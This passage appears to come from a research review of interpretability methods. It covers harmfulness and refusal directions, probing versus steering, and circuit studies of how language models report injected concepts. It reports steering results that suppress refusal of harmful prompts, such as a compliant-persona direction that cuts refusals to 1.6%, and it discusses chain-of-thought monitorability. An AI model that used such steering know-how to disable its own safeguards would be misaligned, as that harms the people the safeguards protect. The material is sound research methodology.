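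At each position, they formed one cluster from harmful instructions that the model refused and another from harmless instructions that it accepted. Harm and refusal coincide in these clusters, so they then looked at where the exceptions fell (harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused).

| Position | Harmful but accepted | Harmless but refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last instruction token | Nearer the harmful, refused cluster | Nearer the harmless, accepted cluster |
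| Last prompt token | Nearer the harmless, accepted cluster | Nearer the harmful, refused cluster |

The activations group by harm at the end of the instruction and by the answer the model is about to give at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring positions, and the last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of exception grouped by harm in all the models.

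The result at the end of the prompt is less surprising than the one at the instruction token. The exceptions were selected by the model's output, and activations so close to the reply are almost certain to group by answer to some extent. At the instruction token, this selection makes the finding harder to obtain. If a model accepts some harmful requests because it fails to detect the harm, the activations for those requests should tend to resemble those for harmless ones, yet they still lay nearer the harmful cluster.

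In an online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers raise another objection. Clustering alone can't rule out that the activations at the end of the prompt still represent harm, and that the exceptions are requests the model has misjudged.

The angle between the directions doesn't settle the matter either. The team computed a harmfulness direction at the instruction token and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt, and in Llama 2 their cosine is only about 0.1. That looks like strong evidence for two concepts, but the directions come from different tokens. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe a hypothetical layer that adds information about the previous token to each token:

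t′ᵢ = tᵢ + A tᵢ₋₁

where A is a matrix. A feature with direction v at the earlier token reappears at the later one with direction Av, which may be nearly perpendicular to v even though it represents the same concept. They call such copies echo features. A model that merely copied its estimate of harm to the end of the prompt could therefore also produce a cosine near zero.

### Reply inversion

Ordinary steering fails to separate the directions too, because adding either one made the models refuse harmless instructions. Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a task, reply inversion, in which harm and refusal call for opposite words. The prompt states that a user wants to make a cake, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. If steering makes the model treat the cake as harmful, the answer should become "Certainly". If steering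 only makes refusal words more likely, the answer should stay "No". The typical results were:

| Task | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless request | Accepts | Refuses when added | Refuses when added |
| Question about a harmless request | "No" | "Certainly" when added | "No" when added |
| Question about a harmful request | "Certainly" | "No" when subtracted | "No" when added |

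The middle row tests the refusal direction poorly, since a vector that did nothing would also leave the answer at "No". The bottom row is more informative because the refusal direction changed the answer there, and the change was the opposite of what a stronger impression of harm would produce. For the harmfulness direction, the top two rows matter most. A push towards agreeable words could explain "Certainly", but it wouldn't make the model refuse an ordinary request.

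The refusal direction therefore looks like a response feature. It may not represent refusal in the full sense, because a model that answers "No" to a question has still answered it. The harmfulness direction behaves more like an upstream cause, since it affects both a judgement and a decision. But the test only shows what adding this direction can do, not how much the model's ordinary refusals depend on it.

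The signal at the instruction token can also remain when the model doesn't refuse. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from those activations and tested it on persuasively worded harmful requests that Qwen2 had accepted. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. *HARC* (2026) likewise reports separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, and extends the analysis to tokens within the reply.

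### Checks in other models

The separation between harmfulness and refusal is better supported as a pattern in the activations than as a causal claim. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. A harmfulness direction at the instruction token separated harmful from harmless requests by about five standard deviations, and its cosine similarity with a refusal direction from further downstream was 0.16.

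When both directions came from the instruction token, however, their cosine was 0.977 (after rescaling each dimension). The refusal direction came from sorting requests by output, into those the model refused and those it complied with. These groups overlap so much with the harmful and harmless groups that subtracting one group from the other gives nearly the same vector in both cases. At that position, "harmfulness" and "refusal" are names for how the researcher sorted the prompts, not for two different things in the model.

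In the reply-inversion test, adding the harm direction flipped 33% of replies from Qwen2.5-14B and first appeared to flip 23% from Llama-3.1-8B. A long enough vector can change answers just by disrupting the model, so Reblitz-Richardson ran a stricter test on Llama, giving the harm direction and a random direction the same length. The harm direction then flipped no replies and pushed them slightly towards "safe". Zhao and colleagues used earlier Llama models, so this doesn't directly contradict their result, but the newer study's evidence for a causal effect comes only from Qwen.

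Reblitz-Richardson measured two outcomes at once in a patching experiment on a third model, OLMo-3-7B. He took 42 matched pairs of requests with opposite moral judgements and moved part of the activations from one request to the other. This was the part in a "moral subspace", a set of directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. Each figure is the share of the full patch's effect that this smaller patch reproduced.

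| Directions patched | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

A single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, more than all 16 moral directions together. This suggests that refusal in OLMo depends on harm and depends little on the wider moral content that affects judgement. But the experiment measured movement along refusal and judgement directions, not changes in the replies, and the estimated difference between the two outcomes, 0.21, has a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The pattern was absent in Llama-3.1-8B, where the shares were 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgement.

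### A persona that acts on refusal

The layer where a researcher intervenes can affect how late in the network a mechanism seems to act. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) derived a direction for a compliant persona from contrasting system prompts. They kept only samples whose replies a judge model rated as coherent and fitting the trait. Adding this direction at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B cut the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%, although over half of the resulting replies were degenerate. The persona and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of −0.18, too far from −1 for simple cancellation to explain the drop.

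Removing the persona component at layer 20 restored the refusal rate to 96.8%. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 did not restore refusals, but adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised the rate to 65.5%. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona stops the model from expressing a refusal it has already computed.

The 96.8% is weak support for that conclusion, because removing the persona component at the layer where they had just added it mostly undoes the intervention. Removal at layer 18 did nothing, as expected, since that layer comes before the addition. Removal at later layers is more informative. At layer 22, removing the persona direction restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. At layer 24, removing the persona direction restored refusals to only 49.8%, so part of the effect had probably spread to other directions by then. The experiment shows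 that a persona direction can override refusal late in the network. But a vector added at layer 20 can't affect earlier layers while the model reads the prompt, so a persona from an ordinary system prompt might act at earlier layers.

### Eleven directions with similar effects

Different kinds of refusal also give different directions, which complicates the idea of a single refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions from different kinds of request, including hate speech, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, typical cosines between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 had much the same effect: refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. The directions differed more in the style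 of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information.

Part of the similarity comes from the design, since Joad and colleagues chose steering strengths that produced at least 90% refusals on harmful prompts. A shared component could explain the rest. Suppose each direction has length 1 and is the sum of a shared component of length c and a unique component, which is perpendicular to the shared one and to the other directions' unique components. The cosine between any two directions is then c², so a cosine of 0.5 means that c is about 0.71. Steering with any of these vectors would therefore add a large amount of the shared component and produce refusals.

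Removing a direction distinguished the categories better. Without the direction derived from safety refusals, models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the vague or unsupported requests, so those refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction.

Joad and colleagues do not present their steering results as proof of causal mediation. They also used SAEs to look for refusal features at the token just before the reply, comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered. To avoid anomalous behaviour, they left out harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused. As in the 2024 study, this filter discards the prompts that could distinguish a harm feature from a refusal feature.

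### Predicting and controlling

A vector can predict a behaviour very well but be poor at producing it. Wattenberg and Viégas call this the predict/control discrepancy, and echo features are one possible reason for it. A probe trained on the last token of a prompt might find Av, an echo of the previous word's toxicity, while the model's next word depends more on v, the original toxicity vector.

Noise can produce the same gap without any copying. Take an activation with only two numbers,

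x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

where s is 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and n is unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 3. On its own, x₁ predicts the concept with an AUROC of only 0.59. Subtracting x₂ removes the noise and predicts it perfectly, so the best probe has weights (1, −1). The mean difference is (1, 0), because x₂ has the same average in both groups. The probe uses x₂ only to cancel noise.

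If later layers respond only to x₁, a push of length 1 along the mean difference has an effect of 1, and the same push along the probe direction has an effect of 0.71. If later layers also subtract x₂, the probe direction has the larger effect, 1.41 compared with 1. So the better steering direction depends on how later layers use the activation, which only an experiment can show.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran such an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested a series of directions

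w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects for the noise, as the best probe does, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted each push so that it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean-difference direction. For truthfulness, the best probe direction moved the model's answers only 21% to 64% as far as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and a direction between them did 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. That gain shrank or vanished when the probing and steering texts matched. Across ten layers, three models and both concepts, steering favoured directions closer to the mean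 difference in 59 of 60 cases.

The labels for truthfulness and sentiment came from existing datasets, so the gap between probe accuracy and steering strength can arise without sorting trials by output. Because of this gap, a researcher who picks a direction by probe accuracy may name a different mechanism from one who picks by steering strength, and neither criterion shows that the direction is upstream.

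For a third concept, "unknown", Sadeghi and Becker did use the models' own answers. They gave each model six tries at a factual question and compared questions it never got right with questions it got right at least once. The models could say "I don't know", and these abstentions made up 68% to 92% of the never-correct group. The mean difference therefore mostly separates questions the model will decline from questions it will answer correctly.

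Steering with this vector increased abstentions by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers varied, but by only 2 to 5 points where it kept repeating the same wrong answer. The vector could produce this pattern by representing missing knowledge, or by making the model readier to say "I don't know", which would change the varying answers first. A vector computed without the abstentions would help to distinguish these explanations, but Sadeghi and Becker did not test one. Asking the model to answer "Certainly" if it doesn't know, a version of reply inversion, could also help.

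## Finding circuits: reported and unreported injected concepts

Steering can show that a direction affects an answer, but it doesn't identify which parts of the network produce the direction or respond to it. Researchers look for those parts through circuit discovery, usually scoring components by their effect on the output. Two studies from 2026 used concept injection to trace how a model comes to report an injection. One found MLP features and the other found attention heads, partly because their selection rules limited what each could find.

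### What a score based on the answer misses

Most circuit studies begin by reducing the output to one number, usually a logit difference. For the question about an injected thought, it is

D = logit("Yes") − logit("No")

The residual stream is a sum of what the components write, so D is close to a sum as well. If feature i has activation aᵢ and writes in direction wᵢ, then

D ≈ Σ aᵢ × (wᵢ · (u_Yes − u_No)) + everything that the features don't cover

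where the u's are the output directions for the two words. Each term in the sum is one feature's direct logit attribution, the score defined earlier. The formula is approximate because the model rescales the residual stream just before the final step, and the calculation treats that rescaling as fixed.

Because the terms add up to D, it is tempting to read them as shares of responsibility for the answer, but they only describe the last step. Suppose a feature G pushes towards "No", and an earlier feature E writes nothing towards either word but inhibits G:

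G = max(0, 2 − 2E)

D = 1 − G

Without an injection, E is 0, G is 2 and D is −1, so the model outputs "no". With an injection, E is 1, G is 0 and D is 1, so it outputs "yes". E changed the answer, but its direct logit attribution is zero in both runs. G's attribution is also zero in the injected run, because G is inactive there. A researcher who scored features only on "yes" runs would miss both E and G.

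Activation patching catches E, since putting its uninjected value into the injected run brings back G and the "No". But patching one component at a time can miss causes that back each other up. If two such features inhibit G, so that

G = max(0, 2 − 2E₁ − 2E₂)

and both are 1 in the injected run, resetting either one leaves G at zero. The researcher has to reset both to see an effect.

### Keeping the prompts that the model gets right

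Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied how a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model responds to misleading hints. They gave it 398 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint claiming that an expert endorsed a particular wrong option. The model chose the endorsed option on 112 questions. To look for the mechanism, they applied the usual filter for correct answers, keeping only the 48 of these questions that the model had answered correctly without the hint.

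They had a good reason for the filter. If the model wasn't right to begin with, its wrong answer is weaker evidence that the hint changed anything. But the discarded questions probably include many on which the model was unsure. A mechanism found in the 48 cases would explain how a hint overrides an answer the model can reach by itself, but it might not explain how a hint determines the model's answer when it is guessing.

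### Sorting concepts by how often the model reports them

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* starts from the split described earlier, which divides 500 concepts at a detection rate of 32%, and from the direction that separates the two groups' average vectors. Macar and colleagues measured each concept's rate over 100 trials, so the split depends far more on the concept's probability of a "yes" than on the randomness of any single answer.

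This comparison can find a property that makes some concepts easier to report, but it couldn't have found the mechanism that detects an injection, because it uses the concept vectors before the later layers respond to them. The logit lens associates the direction with words such as "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. Activations from prompts about code, science and concrete objects lie towards the factual end.

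To measure how much the direction matters, Macar and colleagues swapped each vector's component along it with the corresponding component from a concept in the other group. For often reported concepts, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they kept that component and swapped the rest of the vector, detection fell to 44.4%, so the direction accounts for only part of what makes a concept reportable. Swapping the component along a different direction, fitted to predict detection rates, had a smaller effect, reducing detection from 65.3% to 49.6%. Research on steering vectors has found a similar gap between how well a direction predicts behavior and how well it controls it.

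The same split gives a different direction at a later layer. Steering with the direction from layer 37, where the injection takes place, made replies to ordinary prompts more assertive but no more surprised. Steering with the direction from layer 45 made them both more assertive and more surprised. By layer 45 the network had processed the injected vectors, and the difference between the groups included some of the result of that processing.

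### Layer 45 and the "No" features

To find the mechanism, Macar and colleagues intervened on components after the injection. They reset parts of injected runs to their uninjected state and copied parts of injected runs into uninjected ones.

| Components | Detection when reset in injected runs | Detection when copied into uninjected runs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP at layer 45 | falls from 39.0% to 24.2% | rises |
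| Up to 200 features that most promote "No" | falls from 39.5% to 10.1% | reaches 25.1% at most |
| Up to 200 features that most promote "Yes" | barely changes | stays near zero |
| About 441,000 "evidence carriers" | falls from 38.6% to 13.8% | reaches about 10.5% |

The layer-45 result came from testing every MLP and attention layer after the injection, so no output-based shortlist could have excluded the right layer. The test also includes indirect effects, but it could have missed layers that can compensate for each other, and it doesn't show what layer 45 computes. Without that layer's response, the model still detected 24.2% of injections, well over half of the original rate.

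For more detail, they examined the 200 transcoder features that rank highest for pushing directly towards "No", which they call gate features. The most important one, in layer 45, is most active without an injection, and its activity falls as the injected vector gets stronger, whether they add or subtract the vector.

The drop from 39.5% to 10.1% is less surprising than it looks. By "ablating" a gate, they mean resetting it to its uninjected value, not to zero. That changes D directly by

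(a_uninjected − a_injected) × (w · (u_Yes − u_No))

The second factor is negative for every gate because the gates were selected for that property. The first is positive whenever the injection suppresses the gate. Resetting a suppressed gate therefore pushes the answer towards "No" by construction. The more informative finding is that injections suppress the gates enough to account for a large part of the "yes" answers.

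The gates look like response features. In ordinary text, the top gate is most active around phrases such as "say no" and "oh no", and before the answer "No" on question-and-answer pages. This fits a circuit in which "No" is the default and an injection switches it off. But the selection rule could hardly have picked any other kind of feature, because a feature must write directly towards "No" to rank high.

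Sorting trials by output might have missed even the top gate, whose activation correlates at −0.85 with injection strength but only −0.23 with detection. It is one of many features that push towards "No", so it can affect the answer jointly with the others while predicting it poorly on its own. A feature close to the output therefore won't necessarily stand out when trials are sorted by output.

Resetting the 200 features at the other end of the ranking, which pushed hardest towards "Yes", had no measurable effect on detection. This may be partly because direct logit attribution uses a feature's activation, whereas the effect of resetting depends on how much the injection changed that activation. A feature that promotes "Yes" equally with and without the injection scores high, but resetting it does nothing. That can't be the whole explanation, because injections do activate several of these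 features, including some for surprised interjections. A researcher who searched for the detector among features that promote "Yes" would have found plausible candidates but not the mechanism.

### The evidence carriers

A score based on "Yes" and "No" can't find whatever suppresses the gates, so Macar and colleagues ran another search with four criteria. A feature's activation had to rise with injection strength. It also had to correlate with detection, and with whether the model could name the concept when they made it assume that there was one. Finally, the direction that the feature writes had to oppose the direction that a gate reads:

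w_feature · e_gate < 0

where e_gate is the gate's input direction. They call the features that passed evidence carriers.

These criteria are loose because the two correlations with the model's answers only had to differ from zero, and an unrelated feature would meet the last condition about half the time. The 441,000 carriers make up about 7% of the 6.3 million features in the 24 layers searched. Resetting all of them undoes much of what the injection does to the MLPs, so the fall in detection to 13.8% is weak evidence about any particular feature.

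Their better evidence uses the gate's activation as the outcome instead of the model's answer. For the top gate, they selected the upstream features that raised its activation most when reset. Resetting all of these roughly doubled the gate's activation, from 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950, while resetting features with weak links to the gate had little effect. Some of this increase is expected because they chose the features for their effect on the gate. But it appeared both for "trees", which the model nearly always reports, and for "monuments", which it never reports. The gate was less suppressed for rarely reported concepts, so the model may fail to report them because the evidence is too weak to overcome the default "No".

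Sorting trials by report would probably not have led to the carriers, because many of them respond to particular subjects. Some carriers for the injected concept "granite", for example, respond to geological terms. If a feature were 1 for granite and 0 for every other concept, its average over the 242 often reported concepts would be only 0.004 higher than its average over the others, even if the model always reported granite. Comparing granite injections with uninjected runs would show a difference of 1. Different concepts activate different carriers but suppress many of the same gates, so averaging over concepts favours finding the gates, which are the later stage.

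The study also proposes a score that takes both ends of the process into account. Let s be the injection strength and A a feature's activation. A search based on the cause would rank features by ∂A/∂s, how much they respond to the injection, and a search based on the output would rank them by ∂D/∂A, how much they affect the answer. These two rankings overlap only partially. Steering attribution multiplies the two quantities, and over all the features in one layer of the residual stream the products add up to the total effect of the injection:

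dD/ds = Σ (∂D/∂A) × (∂A/∂s) + an error term for what the SAE fails to reconstruct

A feature scores zero if it doesn't respond to the injection or doesn't affect the answer. Because the derivatives change as the injection gets stronger, Macar and colleagues add up the products over the whole range of strengths. For "bread", the top gate again had a high score. This supports the earlier result but isn't fully independent of it, since both depend on the same transcoders and on the model's answer.

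### Gate heads and router heads

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B could detect an injected concept and locate it. The prompt lists ten labelled words, and the researchers add a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model must answer with the label of the affected word or "none". The researchers read its choice from the logits before it writes anything, so random sampling doesn't affect it.

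They began with the activations at the last prompt token. They sorted injected trials by whether the model reported a position or "none", computed the direction between the two groups, and tested it on new concepts and words. They also used K-means, which groups similar points without labels, to check whether the activations clustered by injection position. The reported and unreported trials separated in the middle layers. The positions formed clear clusters only later, after a sharp jump at layer 24 in Qwen, layer 17 in Llama and layer 29 in Gemma.

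This is a counterexample to the idea that sorting by output leads to later layers than sorting by cause. The chain model predicts that order for a single signal moving along a single path, but this task involves two questions, whether to report an injection and where it was. The last token seems to carry information about whether the model will report an injection before it carries a clear signal about the injection's position. Dismissing the output-sorted difference as a late effect would have meant ignoring the layers that turned out to matter.

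But the gap in layers may be smaller than it appears. A direction fitted to labelled groups can pick up a weak signal that K-means may miss, because K-means follows whatever varies most. The clusters already matched the positions better than chance one layer before the jump. A probe trained on the injected position might have found that information even earlier, and would have been a fairer comparison.

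Zou and colleagues then looked in the middle layers for heads that control whether the model reports a position. They trained a mask to select the 32 heads whose outputs, when copied from an injected run into an uninjected one, most increased position answers. A second mask selected the 32 heads that, when reset in an injected run, most reduced position answers. Because each mask selects its heads jointly, it can find heads that compensate for one another. The two masks shared 16 to 18 heads in each model, compared with about 5 to 8 expected by chance. Resetting these "gate heads" raised the share of "none" answers from 37.7% to 81.5% in Qwen, from 25.3% to 60.7% in Llama and from 23.8% to 80.7% in Gemma.

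To find the heads that select the position, the researchers reset each head in turn and measured the loss of accuracy. One or two "router heads" in each model stood out, all in the layer where the position clusters appear. An injection makes these heads attend to the token just after the affected word. When the researchers forced the heads to attend to the token after a different word, the model named that word on 63% of trials in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 36% in Gemma.

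The most informative experiments manipulated the two groups of heads separately. In the table, "reset" means replacing the heads' outputs with those from an uninjected run.

| "None" answers in injected runs | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing reset | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Router heads reset | 49.3% | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| Gate heads reset, router heads given injected outputs | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |
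| Both reset | 83.4% | 61.4% | 79.4% |

Resetting the gate heads suppressed reports even when the router heads had information about a position, so the gate heads must influence the answer largely by a route that doesn't go through the router heads. In a crossed test, Zou and colleagues combined the gate outputs from an injection at one position with the router outputs from an injection at another. The answer matched the router's position on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's position on 3% to 5%. Because the researchers chose both inputs, sorting trials by answer can't have created this division of labour.

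The crossed patches don't establish that the gate heads are upstream causes. These heads could represent evidence of a disturbance, or they could only make the word "none" less likely. The heads chosen with digits as position labels kept their roles when the researchers switched to letters or words, but "none" was the same word throughout. Changing the word for "no injection" from trial to trial would help to distinguish the two explanations.

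### How the concepts and heads were selected

The models' output also affected which concepts were chosen. Zou and colleagues tested nearly every eligible word in each model's English vocabulary, kept the 3,000 that the model localised best, and then kept the best 300 of those. They tested the final 100 concepts with new candidate words, so luck in the screening doesn't inflate the accuracy figures. But the average accuracies of 44% to 66% are for concepts chosen because the model could localise them.

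The screening particularly weakens the random-direction control, which compares screened concepts with unscreened random directions. Random directions of the same length produced correct positions on only 0% to 7% of trials and didn't raise the rate of position reports above the uninjected level. The researchers take this as evidence against a detector that responds to any large disturbance. The injected vectors were three to six times as long as the activations they were added to, so size alone isn't enough to produce the reports. But testing unscreened concepts would show how much of the difference comes from meaning and how much from selection.

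The masks also depended on the model's answers. For the mask that increases reports, Zou and colleagues used only trials on which the model answered "none" without the injection and named the right position with it. They later compared how these heads respond to concepts that the model reports with high and low accuracy. The injection changed the heads' inputs only slightly more for high-accuracy concepts, but the heads responded to those changes more strongly. In the step that determines attention, the leading change was 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for these concepts, and its alignment with the directions the heads respond to was 1.20 to 1.80 times as strong. This may be why the model reports some concepts better than others. But the researchers had chosen the heads using concepts that the model reports well, so they may have missed heads that respond to the other concepts.

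The choice of components and task also limits what each study can find. Zou and colleagues looked only at attention heads. Their injection affects one earlier token, so attention has to carry the information to the end of the prompt. Macar and colleagues add the vector throughout the question, so an MLP at the last token can respond to it directly. In their study, ablating attention layers one at a time had little effect, and none of the 50 heads with the highest gradient scores made reported concepts easier to distinguish from unreported ones. Neither of these tests would find a group of heads spread over several layers. The two studies' "gates" share a name and have a similar role, but nobody has shown that they belong to the same circuit.

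### Does an injection simply produce "yes"?

All of this assumes that a "yes" reflects some detection of the injection. The main alternative is that injections make "yes" more likely in answer to any question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for this alternative, using Llama-3.1-8B. It compares how much an injection raised "YES" relative to "NO" on a question about an injected thought and on factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. In the most extreme setting, they were 3.19 and 3.22 logits.

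So in that model, responses to the yes-or-no question show no sign of detection beyond a general shift. On average, injections at layers 0 and 4 shifted the model towards "YES", while injections from layer 8 onwards shifted it slightly towards "NO". Even the shift of 3.19 logits didn't change the average answer, because the model started with a preference of 3.96 logits for "NO". The researchers got an apparent detection accuracy of 97.3% in this setting only after subtracting that preference.

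The result also reveals a weakness in control questions when researchers count only the answers. An injection that pushes a model 3 logits towards "yes" reverses a "no" that leads by 2 but not one that leads by 10, so the model can keep answering obvious questions correctly despite the push. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, note that Lindsey's control questions showed no increase in "yes" answers in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and suggest that larger models may not have the problem.

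Harder controls give mixed results. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B. On 20 plain questions, injections rarely changed a "no" to a "yes". But when an absurd claim was presented within the same experimental setup, Qwen's answers affirmed it much more often. At one combination of layer and injection strength, its answers affirmed a feeling of having hands on 29% of trials, and affirmed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow on 16%.

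Lederman and Mahowald also showed the injected model a transcript of another model and asked whether that other model had received an injection. At many layers, it said yes about as often as it did when asked about itself. The simplest explanation is that the model tends to say yes to this kind of question, though it might also have detected a disturbance in itself and attributed it to the model in the transcript. At some layers, it said yes clearly more often about its own injections than in any of the controls, and they base their case for detection on those layers.

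The data also include a measurement from the middle layers, which doesn't depend on the final answer. On trials where the model denied a real injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in those layers was often 10 to 1,000 times its uninjected level. On the plain factual questions, injections mostly left the ratio unchanged or lowered it. Selecting trials where the model said no should make a raised "yes" signal harder to find, so the selection doesn't explain the result.

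Lederman and Mahowald count only coherent answers when they calculate detection rates. Suppose 100 injections produce 60 garbled replies, 12 "yes" answers and 28 "no" answers. Their method gives a detection rate of 30%, or 12 of the 40 coherent answers. Macar and colleagues, who count garbled replies as "no", would report 12%. If one question produces more garbled replies than another, excluding those replies can account for part of the difference between the two questions' detection rates.

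Tasks without a yes-or-no answer avoid the problem more directly, because a general push towards "yes" can't favour the correct answer. When Hahami and colleagues asked which of ten sentences contained the injection, Llama-3.1-8B was right up to 88% of the time (chance is 10%). It identified the stronger of two injections up to 83% of the time (chance is 50%). These scores are far too high to be luck, but they are the best results over many settings and come only from injections in early layers. In the follow-up study on fine-tuning, the same model's average over all settings was 16.8% for locating a sentence and 44.1% for comparing strengths.

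Macar and colleagues offer another argument against the idea that injection simply pushes the model towards "yes". They took pairs of often reported concepts and injected the difference between the two vectors, once in each direction. If detection depended only on how far the injected vector points towards "yes", the model should detect at most one of the two injections, but it detected both in 23.3% of pairs.

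That rules out a single "yes" direction, but their circuit suggests a subtler version of the objection. The gate features become less active when a vector is strong in either direction, and in ordinary text they respond to the word "no". An injection could therefore weaken "no" answers to any question that relies on the same features. Lindsey's control questions produced no extra "yes" answers, but they were tested on Claude models instead of Gemma, and a model that strongly favors "no" could still give that answer when the gates are less active. Recording Gemma's gates during control questions with injections would test this directly. If their activity dropped as much as it does when Gemma is asked about injections, the gates would be part of a general mechanism for saying no that injections happen to disturb.

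### Sites and cases chosen for their best results

Patching is less biased than direct logit attribution only if researchers also choose fairly where to patch and which cases to patch. In the study of misleading hints, Li and colleagues copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it. They scored each patch by how much of the original preference it restored:

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

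where m is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the hinted one. They limited R to values between 0 and 1, and compared questions on which the hint had changed the answer with matched questions on which it hadn't.

They scanned 144 sites (six layers at 24 token positions), with 33 cases in each group. One site appeared to restore the changed answers more than the controls. This difference became negative both when they patched the sites the scan had selected and when they selected sites on some cases and tested them on others.

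A search of this kind would produce an in-sample advantage by chance. If no site had any real effect and the 144 estimates were independent, the largest would still average about 2.6 standard errors above zero. Correlation between neighbouring sites lowers that figure, but a result that looks convincing for a site chosen in advance may mean little for the best of 144. Li and colleagues conclude that their methods did not isolate a compact mechanism, but don't claim that none exists.

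The negative result is also hard to interpret because R divides the patch's effect by the drop in margin that the hint causes. If a control question's margin is 3.0 without the hint and 2.8 with it, a patch that adds 0.2 gives R = 1. If a changed question's margin falls from 3.0 to −2.0, adding the same 0.2 gives R = 0.04. Controls can therefore appear to recover more even if the patch has the same effect on both margins. Reporting the raw change in margin alongside R would make this visible.

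They also selected cases by restoration when they tested whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint more often when patching has a larger effect. They kept only cases with R of at least 0.5, which left 11 of the 48 changed cases and 21 of the 136 controls. The changed cases, but not the controls, also had to beat patches at random layers and in random directions. In the 30 cases they could label clearly, the correlation between mentioning the hint and R was 0.006. Because the filter had removed the lower half of R's possible range, they could easily have missed a real relationship.

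## Designs that vary the cause

A researcher who can set the suspected cause doesn't need to group trials by the model's answers. Instead, the researcher can assign the cause and compare trials by it, force the answer so that it varies independently of the cause, patch the candidate mechanism in both directions, and check the result on fresh trials. Each step leaves a question open that another step can settle.

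Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 trials and injects the bread vector on a random 500. When asked whether it detects an injection, the model answers yes on 200 of those 500 trials and on none of the others. The model has three features. D, a detector, is on whenever the researcher injects a vector. R, a response feature, is on whenever the answer is yes. B is on whenever the injected concept is bread, and has no effect on the answer. For each feature, the table gives the share of trials in one group where it is on, minus the share in the other group.

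| Comparison | Detector D | Response R | Bread feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes against no, injected trials only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes against no, all trials | 0.625 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Injected against uninjected | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

D's gap is 0.625 because D is on in all 200 yes trials and in 300 of the 800 no trials. D is on in every injected trial, so it has no gap among those trials, even if no report can happen without it. Adding the uninjected trials gives D a gap, but R still ranks first. Only sorting by cause ranks D above R, and it also ties B with D.

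### Comparing trials by the cause

Random assignment guards against other differences between injected and uninjected trials, such as differences in the wording of the prompt. Bridgeford, Caffo and colleagues (2025) explain in *How causal perspectives can inform problems in computational neuroscience* that researchers studying people usually have to generalise across individuals who received different treatments. Language models allow a stricter comparison, because a model can process the same prompt twice, once with the vector and once without. Every difference between the two runs at the prompt tokens is then an effect of the injection. To compare the answers, the researcher can use the probability of "yes" in each run instead of sampling an answer, which would add randomness.

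The comparison measures the effect of everything the injection changed, which may be more than the researcher intended. A concept vector adds a concept, disturbs the residual stream and may also make the model less certain. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced the concept vector with random noise of the same length, the probability of "yes" hardly changed, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect. Concept injection shifted that probability by less than 0.2 percentage points on control questions whose answer is always yes or always no, but by up to 25.8 points on questions with clear answers that the model often gets wrong. The largest shift on the introspection questions was 39.1 points, but in several conditions the questions the model often gets wrong shifted more than the introspection questions. The injection may therefore act partly by making the model less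 certain, and comparing injected with uninjected trials can't separate that from the effect of the concept itself.

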